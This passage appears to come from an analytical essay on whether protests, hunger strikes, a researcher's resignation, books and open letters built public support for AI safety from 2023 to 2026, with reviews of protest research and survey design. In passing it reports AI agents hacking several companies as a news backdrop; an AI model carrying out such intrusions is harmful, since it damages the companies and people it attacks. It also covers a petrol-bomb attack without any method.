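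The killing itself, which a bystander filmed, could have caused some of this change. Reny and Newman looked at 15 other police killings of unarmed Black civilians that didn't set off national protests, and found little or no change in attitudes toward the police afterward. That suggests protest mattered, although probably few of those killings had footage as shocking. Living near a protest made almost no difference. People who followed politics and the news changed their views, while those who ignored both showed no significant change, so the protests probably worked mainly through news coverage.

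These results complicate the idea that sympathisers have little room to agree more. How much room they have depends on the demand. A Democrat who already believed that Black Americans face discrimination could still have had a fairly good opinion of the police. Likewise, someone who strongly favours safety testing for AI may be undecided about halting its development, so a protest could still sway them.

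### Matching the protest to the audience

In the review *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues (2023) argue that studies of protest seem to contradict one another because they mix different tactics, audiences and outcomes. When they sorted earlier studies by all three, they found that peaceful, legal protest was best at mobilising sympathisers, an unwelcome result for activists who hope drama will do this. Disruption was more effective at getting people who resist a movement to accept policy changes.

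They attribute this to the two audiences wanting different things. Sympathisers already want the movement to succeed, so the challenge is to get them to join. They identify most easily with protesters who seem reasonable and similar to themselves, and they can attend a legal march with little sacrifice. Opponents mainly want the protests to stop. They can ignore a march, but they may make concessions to end a disruption.

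*Disrupting the System Constructively*, by Shuman, Saguy and colleagues, studied nonviolent rule-breaking, such as strikes and sit-ins. According to the later review, this raised support for policy change among resistant people more than either legal protest or violence did. It worked because it was disruptive but the protesters still seemed constructive, meaning that people believed they would stop once they got what they asked for. Opponents have little reason to concede if they expect the disruption to continue anyway. The review also cites research finding that sit-ins during the American civil rights movement helped to change policy even in counties where 58% had voted for segregation, but were least effective where support for segregation was extremely high.

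The two studies that compared people by their prior views don't fit this pattern well. In Bugden's experiment, civil disobedience won over some Democrats and no Republicans, and the Floyd protests, some of which were violent, mostly changed the views of people who already sympathised. This may be because a blockade doesn't disrupt the lives of Republicans who only read about it, so they have no reason to offer concessions to end it. By the same reasoning, activists who blocked the entrance to an AI company would put pressure on the company but not on most voters.

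The review's conclusion about sympathisers also depends on a broad definition of mobilisation, which includes saying "I support the protest" as well as attending one, so some of the evidence concerns attitudes rather than action. One study it cites did measure turnout. It used machine learning to identify violence in photographs posted from protests in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela, and found that fewer people attended later protests when the photographs showed protesters being violent. This is good evidence that violence deters supporters, but it doesn't show that a peaceful blockade would deter them.

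Shuman and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary. Few studies have measured mobilisation and policy change together, and most of the research comes from Western democracies.

### Why sympathisers also turned against extreme protest

*The activist's dilemma* reports that the negative effects of extreme protest were "largely independent" of people's prior views, which seems to contradict the idea that sympathisers respond better to disruption than other people do. Willer told Stanford Graduate School of Business that this surprised the researchers, who had expected people to make allowances for groups on their own side.

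Much of the apparent conflict between their findings arises because Feinberg and colleagues mostly compared extreme protest with moderate protest, while Bugden compared each kind of protest with none. If, compared with no protest, civil disobedience raised Democrats' support for a movement by 3 points and a march raised it by 6, Bugden's comparison would show that civil disobedience gained 3 points, and Feinberg's would show that it lost 3. Feinberg's comparison is more useful to an activist choosing between a blockade and a march.

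The studies also measured different things. Feinberg's experiments most consistently found a drop in support for the protesters, whereas Reny and Newman measured opinions of the police and of discrimination. Some of Feinberg's scenarios were also much harsher than ordinary civil disobedience.

Feinberg's experiment on the anti-Trump blockade, which had a no-protest control group, found a backfire, but Bugden found none. This disagreement could come from the difference in issue or from chance. The "largely independent" result is also weaker than it sounds, because an experiment can be large enough to detect that extreme protest lowers support but far too small to detect that it lowers support less among sympathisers.

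Disruption may lead some sympathisers to act even if it lowers their opinion of the activists. A researcher who worked on two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, told Anthropocene Magazine that disruptive climate protests may "motivate some people to act". Those people might well give their time or money to a different group in the same movement.

### The radical flank effect

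The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's radical groups have on support for its moderate ones. It can be positive if the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, or negative if people judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical aims, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, and whether it used radical tactics, such as throwing stones at oil company employees' cars.

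| Attitude to the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.78 | 59.02 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group (100-point scale) | 48.88 | 53.13 |

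Radical tactics by the first group helped the second group on every measure, but the gains were small (0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations). Radical aims made almost no difference. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on already agreeing with the movement. Support for climate policy and for animal rights more broadly didn't fall.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. A movement can still benefit from such tactics if legislators deal with the moderates and ignore the radicals.

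The design made a positive result more likely, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easy to see, whereas in real life a person may hear about them months apart. Opponents of a movement also try to convince the public that its radicals and moderates are the same people, which nobody did in the experiments. No participants read only about the moderate group, so the results show that a radical group helps a moderate group more than a second moderate group does, but not whether it helps more than having no second group.

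Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in a study of Just Stop Oil, published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. From 7 to 11 November 2022, a few activists at a time climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the week or so after. The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004).

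The protests probably caused only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil increased by 0.21 points between the surveys, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the observed 0.06. COP27, that year's United Nations climate conference, began on 6 November and could account for much of the rest.

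Awareness is also hard to measure. After the protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but around 60% also claimed to have heard of an organisation the researchers had invented. *Protest movements*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such before-and-after surveys are extremely vulnerable to people giving the answers they think researchers want. Comparing each person's answers across the two surveys removes the effect of a consistent tendency to say yes, but not the influence of the first survey, which described a radical and a moderate group side by side and may have created some of the contrast the researchers later measured.

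The radical flank effect in this study was a gain in goodwill towards Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil didn't become measurably more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth, or more supportive of climate policies. Greater awareness was associated with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less support among those who didn't, which is a weak sign of polarisation. This pattern was statistically significant when the researchers compared different people, but not when they tracked changes in each person (p = 0.14), which is the better test of cause.

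### Whether AI safety has moderates who could benefit

Social Change Lab thinks the radical flank effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. AI safety is a much smaller movement than environmentalism. Half of Britons said they supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests, whereas few people could probably name any AI safety organisation. A poll asking people whether they had heard of one would overstate awareness, judging by how many claimed to know an invented group.

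A moderate group doesn't have to be famous to benefit. Participants in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues had never heard of either group, but they read about both. For the same to happen outside an experiment, a news report about activists who chained themselves to an AI company's doors would have to mention the moderate group and describe it as separate. Otherwise readers would have nobody to compare the activists with, and might take them to represent everyone who worries about losing control of AI.

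Readers may also compare the activists with people outside any campaign. A scientist who warns about extinction, or a legislator who proposes compulsory testing, might seem more moderate next to an arrested protester. This is a guess, because Simpson and colleagues tested only groups within one movement. If it is right, protest could help more people working on AI safety than the small number of organisations suggests.

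Moderates may not need to tone down their demands. Because radical aims had so little effect in the experiments, an organisation that wants an international halt to AI development could perhaps still count as moderate if it kept to petitions and legal marches. However, the most radical aim that Simpson and colleagues tested in the climate experiment was already familiar to many people, and a halt to AI may seem stranger to the public.

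### An audience that came to hear about extinction

A sympathetic audience can reveal little about the public, as a Harvard event in March 2026 shows. Nate Soares spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about AI and extinction he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

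| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value, so the median could only stay where it was or jump to the next value. The mean rose by about six percentage points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The researchers also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to intervene could have thought the real risk was lower than their answer.

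On the global priority question, agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of only two or three people, because almost everyone already agreed. About 11 people moved up to "strongly agree", a change that a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

Despite its wording, this question measured agreement, not priority, because respondents didn't have to rank the risk against anything else. The survey also had no questions about whether they planned to donate, write to a legislator or join a group.

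It can't show what the public thinks either. About 180 people chose to attend an evening event about extinction, and about half answered both surveys. Of those 89, only one had never heard the argument before, and 42 had heard a great deal about it or considered themselves experts. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement about global priority, compared with 93% here. AI had advanced a good deal in between, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

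Pollsters can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it lacks. That wouldn't work here, because they could adjust for age or occupation but not for the interest in AI risk that brought people to the event. The researchers suggest that the gap between their 96% and the 70% of American voters who agreed in 2023 is consistent with concern having grown as AI improved, but it is equally consistent with no growth.

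The survey is better evidence that the event changed the views of those who attended, since it compares the same people before and after. But it had no comparison group that spent the hour doing something else, and everyone answered the second round straight after the event. Asking them again a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

### Mistaking applause for persuasion

Activists face the same problem as the researchers at Harvard, because after a protest they hear mostly from people who already agreed with them. This may help explain why the activists surveyed by Feinberg and colleagues expected extreme protest to increase popular support.

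Suppose a group blocks the entrance to an AI company in a city of a million adults, 600,000 of whom want strict controls on advanced AI. The next day, 500 people join the group, donations double and the group's video of the protest gets many admiring comments. Meanwhile, 10,000 residents who had favoured strict controls stop supporting them because they now think people who worry about AI are cranks. None of them tells the group, so the organisers would see the protest as a success even though support for strict controls had fallen from 60% to 59%.

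The organisers might still be right to call it a success. Five hundred committed members could put more pressure on the city's politicians than 10,000 people who had never acted on their opinion, provided the new members stayed active. But this success would come from mobilising people who already agreed, so it would give the organisers no reason to tell politicians that the public was coming round to their view. To find out whether public opinion was changing, they would need to survey a random sample of residents, most of whom would never have watched the video, before and after the blockade.

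## Dramatic advocacy about AI from 2023 to 2026

Protests about AI safety grew from two people in London in 2023 to between several hundred and a thousand there in November 2026. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public before and after any of them, so their effect on opinion is unknown. A researcher's resignation won AI safety the most attention in these years and helped bring the protest groups many new supporters.

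### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, doesn't let its members do anything illegal, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer. Members of Stop AI, which opposes building superintelligence at all, practice civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and without violence.

Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike over AI in 2025, organised a protest called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco in March 2026. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, one of the protest's demands was that chief executives of AI companies commit to pausing development if everyone else does too. An executive could accept this without falling behind competitors, so refusing is hard to justify, but the demand is harder to explain to a passer-by than "stop".

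In 2026, groups that mainly work on other causes also took up AI. Extinction Rebellion, the climate group, marched against AI in December. WeMove Europe, which campaigns on many issues, started a petition in August after AI agents hacked several companies. Its *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) calls for stronger data protection and a temporary pause on the most powerful systems until governments draft a treaty. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions founded Irreplaceable, an American organisation that campaigns for federal laws on AI.

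These newcomers don't necessarily care about AI safety. Pull The Plug, a British group, organised the December march with Extinction Rebellion. Its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists harms including misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, but doesn't mention loss of control or extinction. It would be a mistake to count everyone on that march as a supporter of AI safety, just as it would be to count every opponent of a data centre as one.

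### Blockades, arrests and hunger strikes

Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office several times in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena in the activists' case. The incident probably drew more coverage than any of the blockades, but a reader could follow the story without learning why the activists had blocked the entrance.

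Later that month OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat. Transformer reports that the suspect was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned all violence. Even an unproven allegation damages a group that wants the public to see its lawbreaking as peaceful.

The hunger strikes began in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing towards superintelligence. Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and a few other activists fasted elsewhere, including in India. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

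Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that he wanted to do something harder to ignore. He thought activists could pressure a company only by turning up every day and "actually being annoying". He also saw little need to persuade the public, since polls already showed support for regulation. He thought people needed to hear that they could tell their representatives about that support.

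Research on disruptive protest may be a poor guide to hunger strikes. In the experiments on the activist's dilemma, people turned against protesters whose actions harmed others or caused serious disruption. A man sitting on a pavement without food inconveniences hardly anyone, so the public has less reason to resent him. The greater danger may be that people who consider the threat unlikely find his sacrifice so disproportionate that they dismiss both him and the threat. None of the protest experiments described so far tested this.

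### How the crowds grew

*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) describes PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Alistair Stewart organised it, and the only other person there was Joseph Miller, who now runs the group. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, once said the crowds were small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

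| Date | Protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, London | 2 |
| February 2026 | PauseAI march, London | More than 300 |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI march, London | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 |
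| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug march, London | Hundreds |

In February the London marchers walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, and demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Reports differ on how much the crowd had grown by November. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language article from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, mentions hundreds of marchers. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports about 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called it the group's largest rally so far. These reports don't strictly conflict, since "hundreds" could mean 900. But it could also mean 400, which would be modest growth, whereas a crowd of 1,000 would mean that turnout had tripled in nine months.

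Both figures are small by the standards of other movements. London police arrested more people during Extinction Rebellion's ten days of blockades in April 2019 than marched with PauseAI in November 2026.

Counting people at one site can also understate the size of a movement that protests in many places at once. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI on 20 October, but Irreplaceable had organised rallies across 50 American cities and campuses that day. If each rally had drawn 24 people, the total would have been 1,200, more than at any of the London marches.

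Protesters explained AI safety more clearly at some protests than at others. Marchers in London in November told Anadolu that they feared human extinction and loss of control. One of them, a 33-year-old called Chris, admitted it sounded like science fiction, then asked for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people knew how to do it safely. Readers new to the issue could have followed that. In San Francisco in March, one protester wished on a sign that companies' GPUs, the chips that run AI, would "chip and shatter", which would have meant little to most people walking past. At the October walkout, signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", so onlookers would mostly have learned about corporate power and water.

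### The firebomb attack of April 2026

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier in the year, he had written online about extinction risk from AI. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old.

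There is no sign that any protest group took part in the attack. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, and the group said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". People who work on AI safety also quickly condemned the attack.

Some users of Reddit and Instagram joked about the petrol bomb or asked where they could contribute to the man's bail, much as others had celebrated the killing of an American health insurance executive in 2024. These comments show that some people were pleased, but not how many, because people who were appalled had less reason to post. They are also little evidence of concern about extinction risk. Transformer cites the journalist Brian Merchant's view that the anger is directed at unaccountable billionaires.

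The attack raised the question of whether warnings about extinction encourage violence. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone could conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Transformer points out that climate activists have talked about existential stakes for decades without causing the violence one might expect, and argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. One attack can't settle this, but groups have reason to be careful with their language either way. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him, because clips emerged of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

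No poll appears to have measured how the attack affected support for AI safety. The share of Gallup respondents who named technology as the country's main problem rose slightly in April and fell back in May, but both changes could easily be chance. Gallup usually interviews people in the first half of the month, so some of the April answers probably came before the attack. Research on other movements suggests that violence reduces support for them, though people may not hold a movement responsible for one man acting alone.

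### A resignation that reached more people than the marches

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that within about two days Coxon's post had 24.1 million views and Hubinger's had 40.2 million. Fewer people must have seen them, because one person can account for several views.

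Coxon appeared on CNN the next day, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

Earlier warnings, some from much more eminent people, had not spread as Coxon's did. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports several possible reasons, including that the Hugging Face attack had recently given people a real example of AI going wrong and that the public was increasingly worried about data centres and jobs. If these explanations are right, the same resignation might have attracted little notice in 2024, and Coxon deserves only part of the credit for the attention it got.

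A public resignation, like a hunger strike, demands a sacrifice from the person who does it and disrupts hardly anyone else. But Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was hard to say that he didn't understand the technology. Current employees publicly agreed with him within hours, whereas a hunger striker has to persuade journalists that insiders share his fears.

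Coxon's warning was weakened by not saying what people should do about it, as Forlini (2026) pointed out at the time in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. The protest groups could tell people what to do. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, and Miller said that many of them were joining for the first time. The campaign then protested outside Downing Street on 15 or 16 September (reports disagree about the day). IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) took its headline from Hubinger's estimate, so the news about the researchers helped the protest get coverage.

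Powerful people also responded to the warnings. Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology, which seems to refer more to the researchers than to the marchers. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of AI safety concerns, and Dario Amodei called for "pacing" at the frontier. The attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure, so the resignation may only have hastened these statements.

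### What books and open letters achieve

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025, during the hunger strikes, and became a *New York Times* bestseller. A book can explain the argument for extinction risk much better than a placard, but only to people willing to spend several hours on it. The book also gave Soares a reason to tour and give talks. He spoke at the San Francisco protest in March 2026, a month after he and Yudkowsky met US Senator Bernie Sanders. The book may therefore have had more effect through politicians and journalists than through its readers, though nobody has shown this.

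More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 100,000 signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. These numbers are not comparable with the 300 people who spent an afternoon marching through London, because signing takes only a minute.

A letter can show that very different organisations agree, which is hard to show with a small protest. The backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from March, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. A legislator who could ignore a few hundred protesters might pay more attention to a teachers' union and a church group that want the same thing. But such letters are unlikely to make an issue salient to people who don't read them.

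### What anyone measured

The evidence on AI protests is much poorer than the evidence on Animal Rising's protest at the Grand National, for which researchers had both article counts and surveys:

| Action | Coverage | Did it explain AI safety? | Opinion or priority | Joining or giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI's blockades | Some, but no count | Probably not to most readers | Not measured | No figures |
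| Hunger strikes, 2025 | Several countries, but no count | Yes, with one clear demand | Not measured | No figures |
| San Francisco march, March 2026 | Some, but no count | Partly | Not measured | No figures |
| PauseAI's London marches, 2026 | Some, but no count | Yes | Not measured | No figures |
| Irreplaceable walkout, October 2026 | Some, but no count | Mostly other harms | Not measured | No figures |
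| London march, December 2026 | Some, but no count | Mostly other harms | Not measured | No figures |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Bestseller | Yes, at length | Not measured | No figures |
| Coxon's resignation | 24.1 million views of one post | The danger, but not a remedy | No matching surveys before and after | Tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK's campaign |

A few national polls happened to be taken around the time of these events. In October 2025, after the hunger strikes and the book, 53% of 1,770 Americans surveyed by Yahoo News and YouGov thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is higher than the 46% who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but the questions were different. Hardly anyone named technology as the country's main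 problem in October 2025.

Worry was rising around the time of Coxon's resignation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend. Yet only 1% of respondents to Gallup's open question named technology in September, the same as in August. Some of Gallup's interviews probably took place before the resignation, but 40 million views don't seem to have made AI safety a national priority.

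The growing gap between liberals and conservatives should worry activists who want support from both. In 2023 the two groups were almost equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and slipped to 44% among conservatives. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US had warned in 2025 that AI must not become as polarised as climate change. The figures can't show whether protest contributed to the gap, because much else happened in those three years, including a change of president.

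The sign-ups are the best evidence that anyone acted, although Foot also attributes them to the news about AI agents hacking companies. They may not show much lasting commitment. "Tens of thousands" implies at least 20,000 people, so even if all 1,000 marchers in November had joined in September, at most one new supporter in 20 marched. Many may live far from London or have given money instead. But Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described the grassroots groups in late November as very underfunded. Gates founded one such group and was appealing for money, so this assessment is not neutral.

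### How to separate a protest from the news around it

Suppose more people had named AI as a major problem in a poll a week after PauseAI's November march than in one a week before it. The march might have caused the rise, but so might a new model, another hacking incident or a warning from a scientist. AI companies release models so often that few weeks pass without such news. Protesters also respond to the news, as they did after Coxon's resignation, so concern may already be rising when they march.

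A comparison between places would help. Imagine that activists march in one city but not in another, and that an AI company releases a much-discussed model in the same week. These figures are invented:

| City | Named AI before | Named AI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a march | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
| Without a march | 2% | 4% | +2 points |

People in both cities heard about the model, so the two-point rise in the second city estimates the model's effect. Subtracting that from the three-point rise in the first city leaves one point for the march. This works only if the model would have affected both cities equally, so activists should choose the city at random rather than march where people are already angry. They would also need many cities, because a local event such as a factory closure could distort a comparison between two.

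National coverage of the march would also reach the second city, so the comparison would underestimate the march's effect. To address this, researchers could add an experiment like Vandeweerdt's, in which some people read real news articles about a protest. They would randomly assign people to read about the march, the new model, both or something unrelated. This would show the effect of each story on its own and whether a protest has more effect on people who have just read about a powerful new model. It wouldn't show how many people come across either story in ordinary life, but researchers could estimate that with a survey like YouGov's (2026), which asks Britons each week which news story they have heard most about.

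The surveys would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual level of statistical significance, each survey needs roughly this many people:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who name AI before and after the march. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people in each survey. If the march reaches only a fifth of the public and doubles the share among them, the national figure rises from 1% to 1.2%, and each survey needs about 43,000 people. A normal poll of 1,000 would almost certainly miss a rise that small. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the number needed, although the first interview might make them think about AI.

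Researchers should ask the open question first, before any mention of AI, and then ask about support for specific policies and for the protesters. They should also ask whether people have heard of the protest and of one that never took place, since so many Britons claimed to know an invented climate group. Repeating the survey some months later would show whether any change had lasted, and the groups' own records could show how many new members had stayed.

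Activists could make such a study easier by planning for it. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a membership group called Firebell whose members would "make noise" about the danger from AI, for example by ringing bells across a city at eight every evening. Grace doesn't present this as an experiment, but if members chose at random which cities would ring bells first, researchers could compare those cities with the ones still waiting. Most residents would learn of the protest by hearing it.

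## Whether AI safety advocates should seek public attention

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a public campaign would help. Supporters think AI companies will get the laws they want if voters don't get involved. Opponents think that voters will demand laws that do little about severe risks, and that a clumsy campaign could discredit the experts legislators already listen to. After a summer of hacking incidents and a wave of public warnings in September 2026, members of Congress wrote the toughest bills on advanced AI so far, but none had passed by early December.

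### Who wants a movement and who doesn't

Holly Elmore and PauseAI believe that politicians will not restrain AI companies without public pressure, and that protests build that pressure. Elmore thinks large protests grow out of small ones, so someone has to start with a few dozen people. PauseAI activists report that politicians ask lobbyists where the protests are if AI is so dangerous. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust industry, while some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as "good guys".

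Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, would rather keep AI safety separate from activism. They argue that passers-by learn very little from a protest about why the protesters are worried, and that many people associate protest with vandalism and cranks. A company that wanted to discredit AI safety could easily encourage that association. They also doubt Elmore's account of how protests grow, because the campaign against a new railway station in Stuttgart seemed to become large almost at once.

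Defenders of small protests reply that such campaigns drew on older movements. They point out that Germany's environmental movement was ready to organise mass protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. PauseAI's experience in September 2026 fits this reply fairly well, since the people who signed up after Jacob Coxon's resignation needed an existing group to join.

Social Change Lab thinks a movement needs varied tactics and an agreed goal. Its researcher Cathy Rogers told Transformer that some climate groups try to change how the public thinks, while others press for particular policies through local campaigns, shareholder votes or elections. This mixture works because the groups all want to slow and reverse warming. Striking screenwriters, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about loss of control share no such goal, and Rogers isn't sure they could find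 one.

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence, lists five things movements need: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. In 2025 AI safety was short of nearly all of them. By late 2026 the attack on Hugging Face had provided a plausible triggering event and legislators were more receptive, but most people who were angry about AI were angry about issues other than safety.

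Trippenbach and colleagues would therefore campaign on everyday harms such as lost jobs. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety advocates are worried about a few unaccountable people gathering enormous power, and that these harms are symptoms of that problem. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

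Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the most detailed case against a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht argues that AI safety is a poor fit for a broad coalition because the policies it calls for keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be making an unworkable demand. Members also couldn't tell whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

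The argument about changing policies applies better to technical rules than to PauseAI's main demand. Leicht's own example of a goal that united very different people is Brexit, and an international halt to AI development is just as simple and ambitious. A movement could stick to that demand, though a halt may be a bad policy or impossible to win.

### The theory behind seeking attention

Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, describes a theory that many people in AI policy share, in which salience makes politicians interested and politicians then follow public opinion. With its first and last steps added, the theory has four premises:

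1. Seeking attention makes AI safety salient.
2. Politicians take an interest in salient issues.
3. Interested politicians do what the public wants.
4. The resulting laws reduce the risk of severe harm.

If each of the four premises had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the plan would work about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Lobbying also involves several uncertain steps, so this isn't necessarily an objection. But a campaign that failed only at the last step might do more harm than one that nobody noticed, because politicians could satisfy the public's demand for regulation with the wrong law.

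Attention to AI has grown mostly without help from safety advocates. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an AI safety march of about 300 people with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, but local opposition is also well organised. The essay counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states that oppose data centres, and reports that the number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026.

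Rogers cites Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, as a more encouraging precedent. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. British gas prices were also rising steeply at the time, which would have made people think about insulation anyway.

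### Attention brings bills more easily than votes

Politicians respond to attention. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that several bipartisan efforts to regulate AI appeared in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited recent hacking by AI agents and demanded a vote on their bill to assess and monitor AI systems. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill that would make companies build a "kill switch" into their systems.

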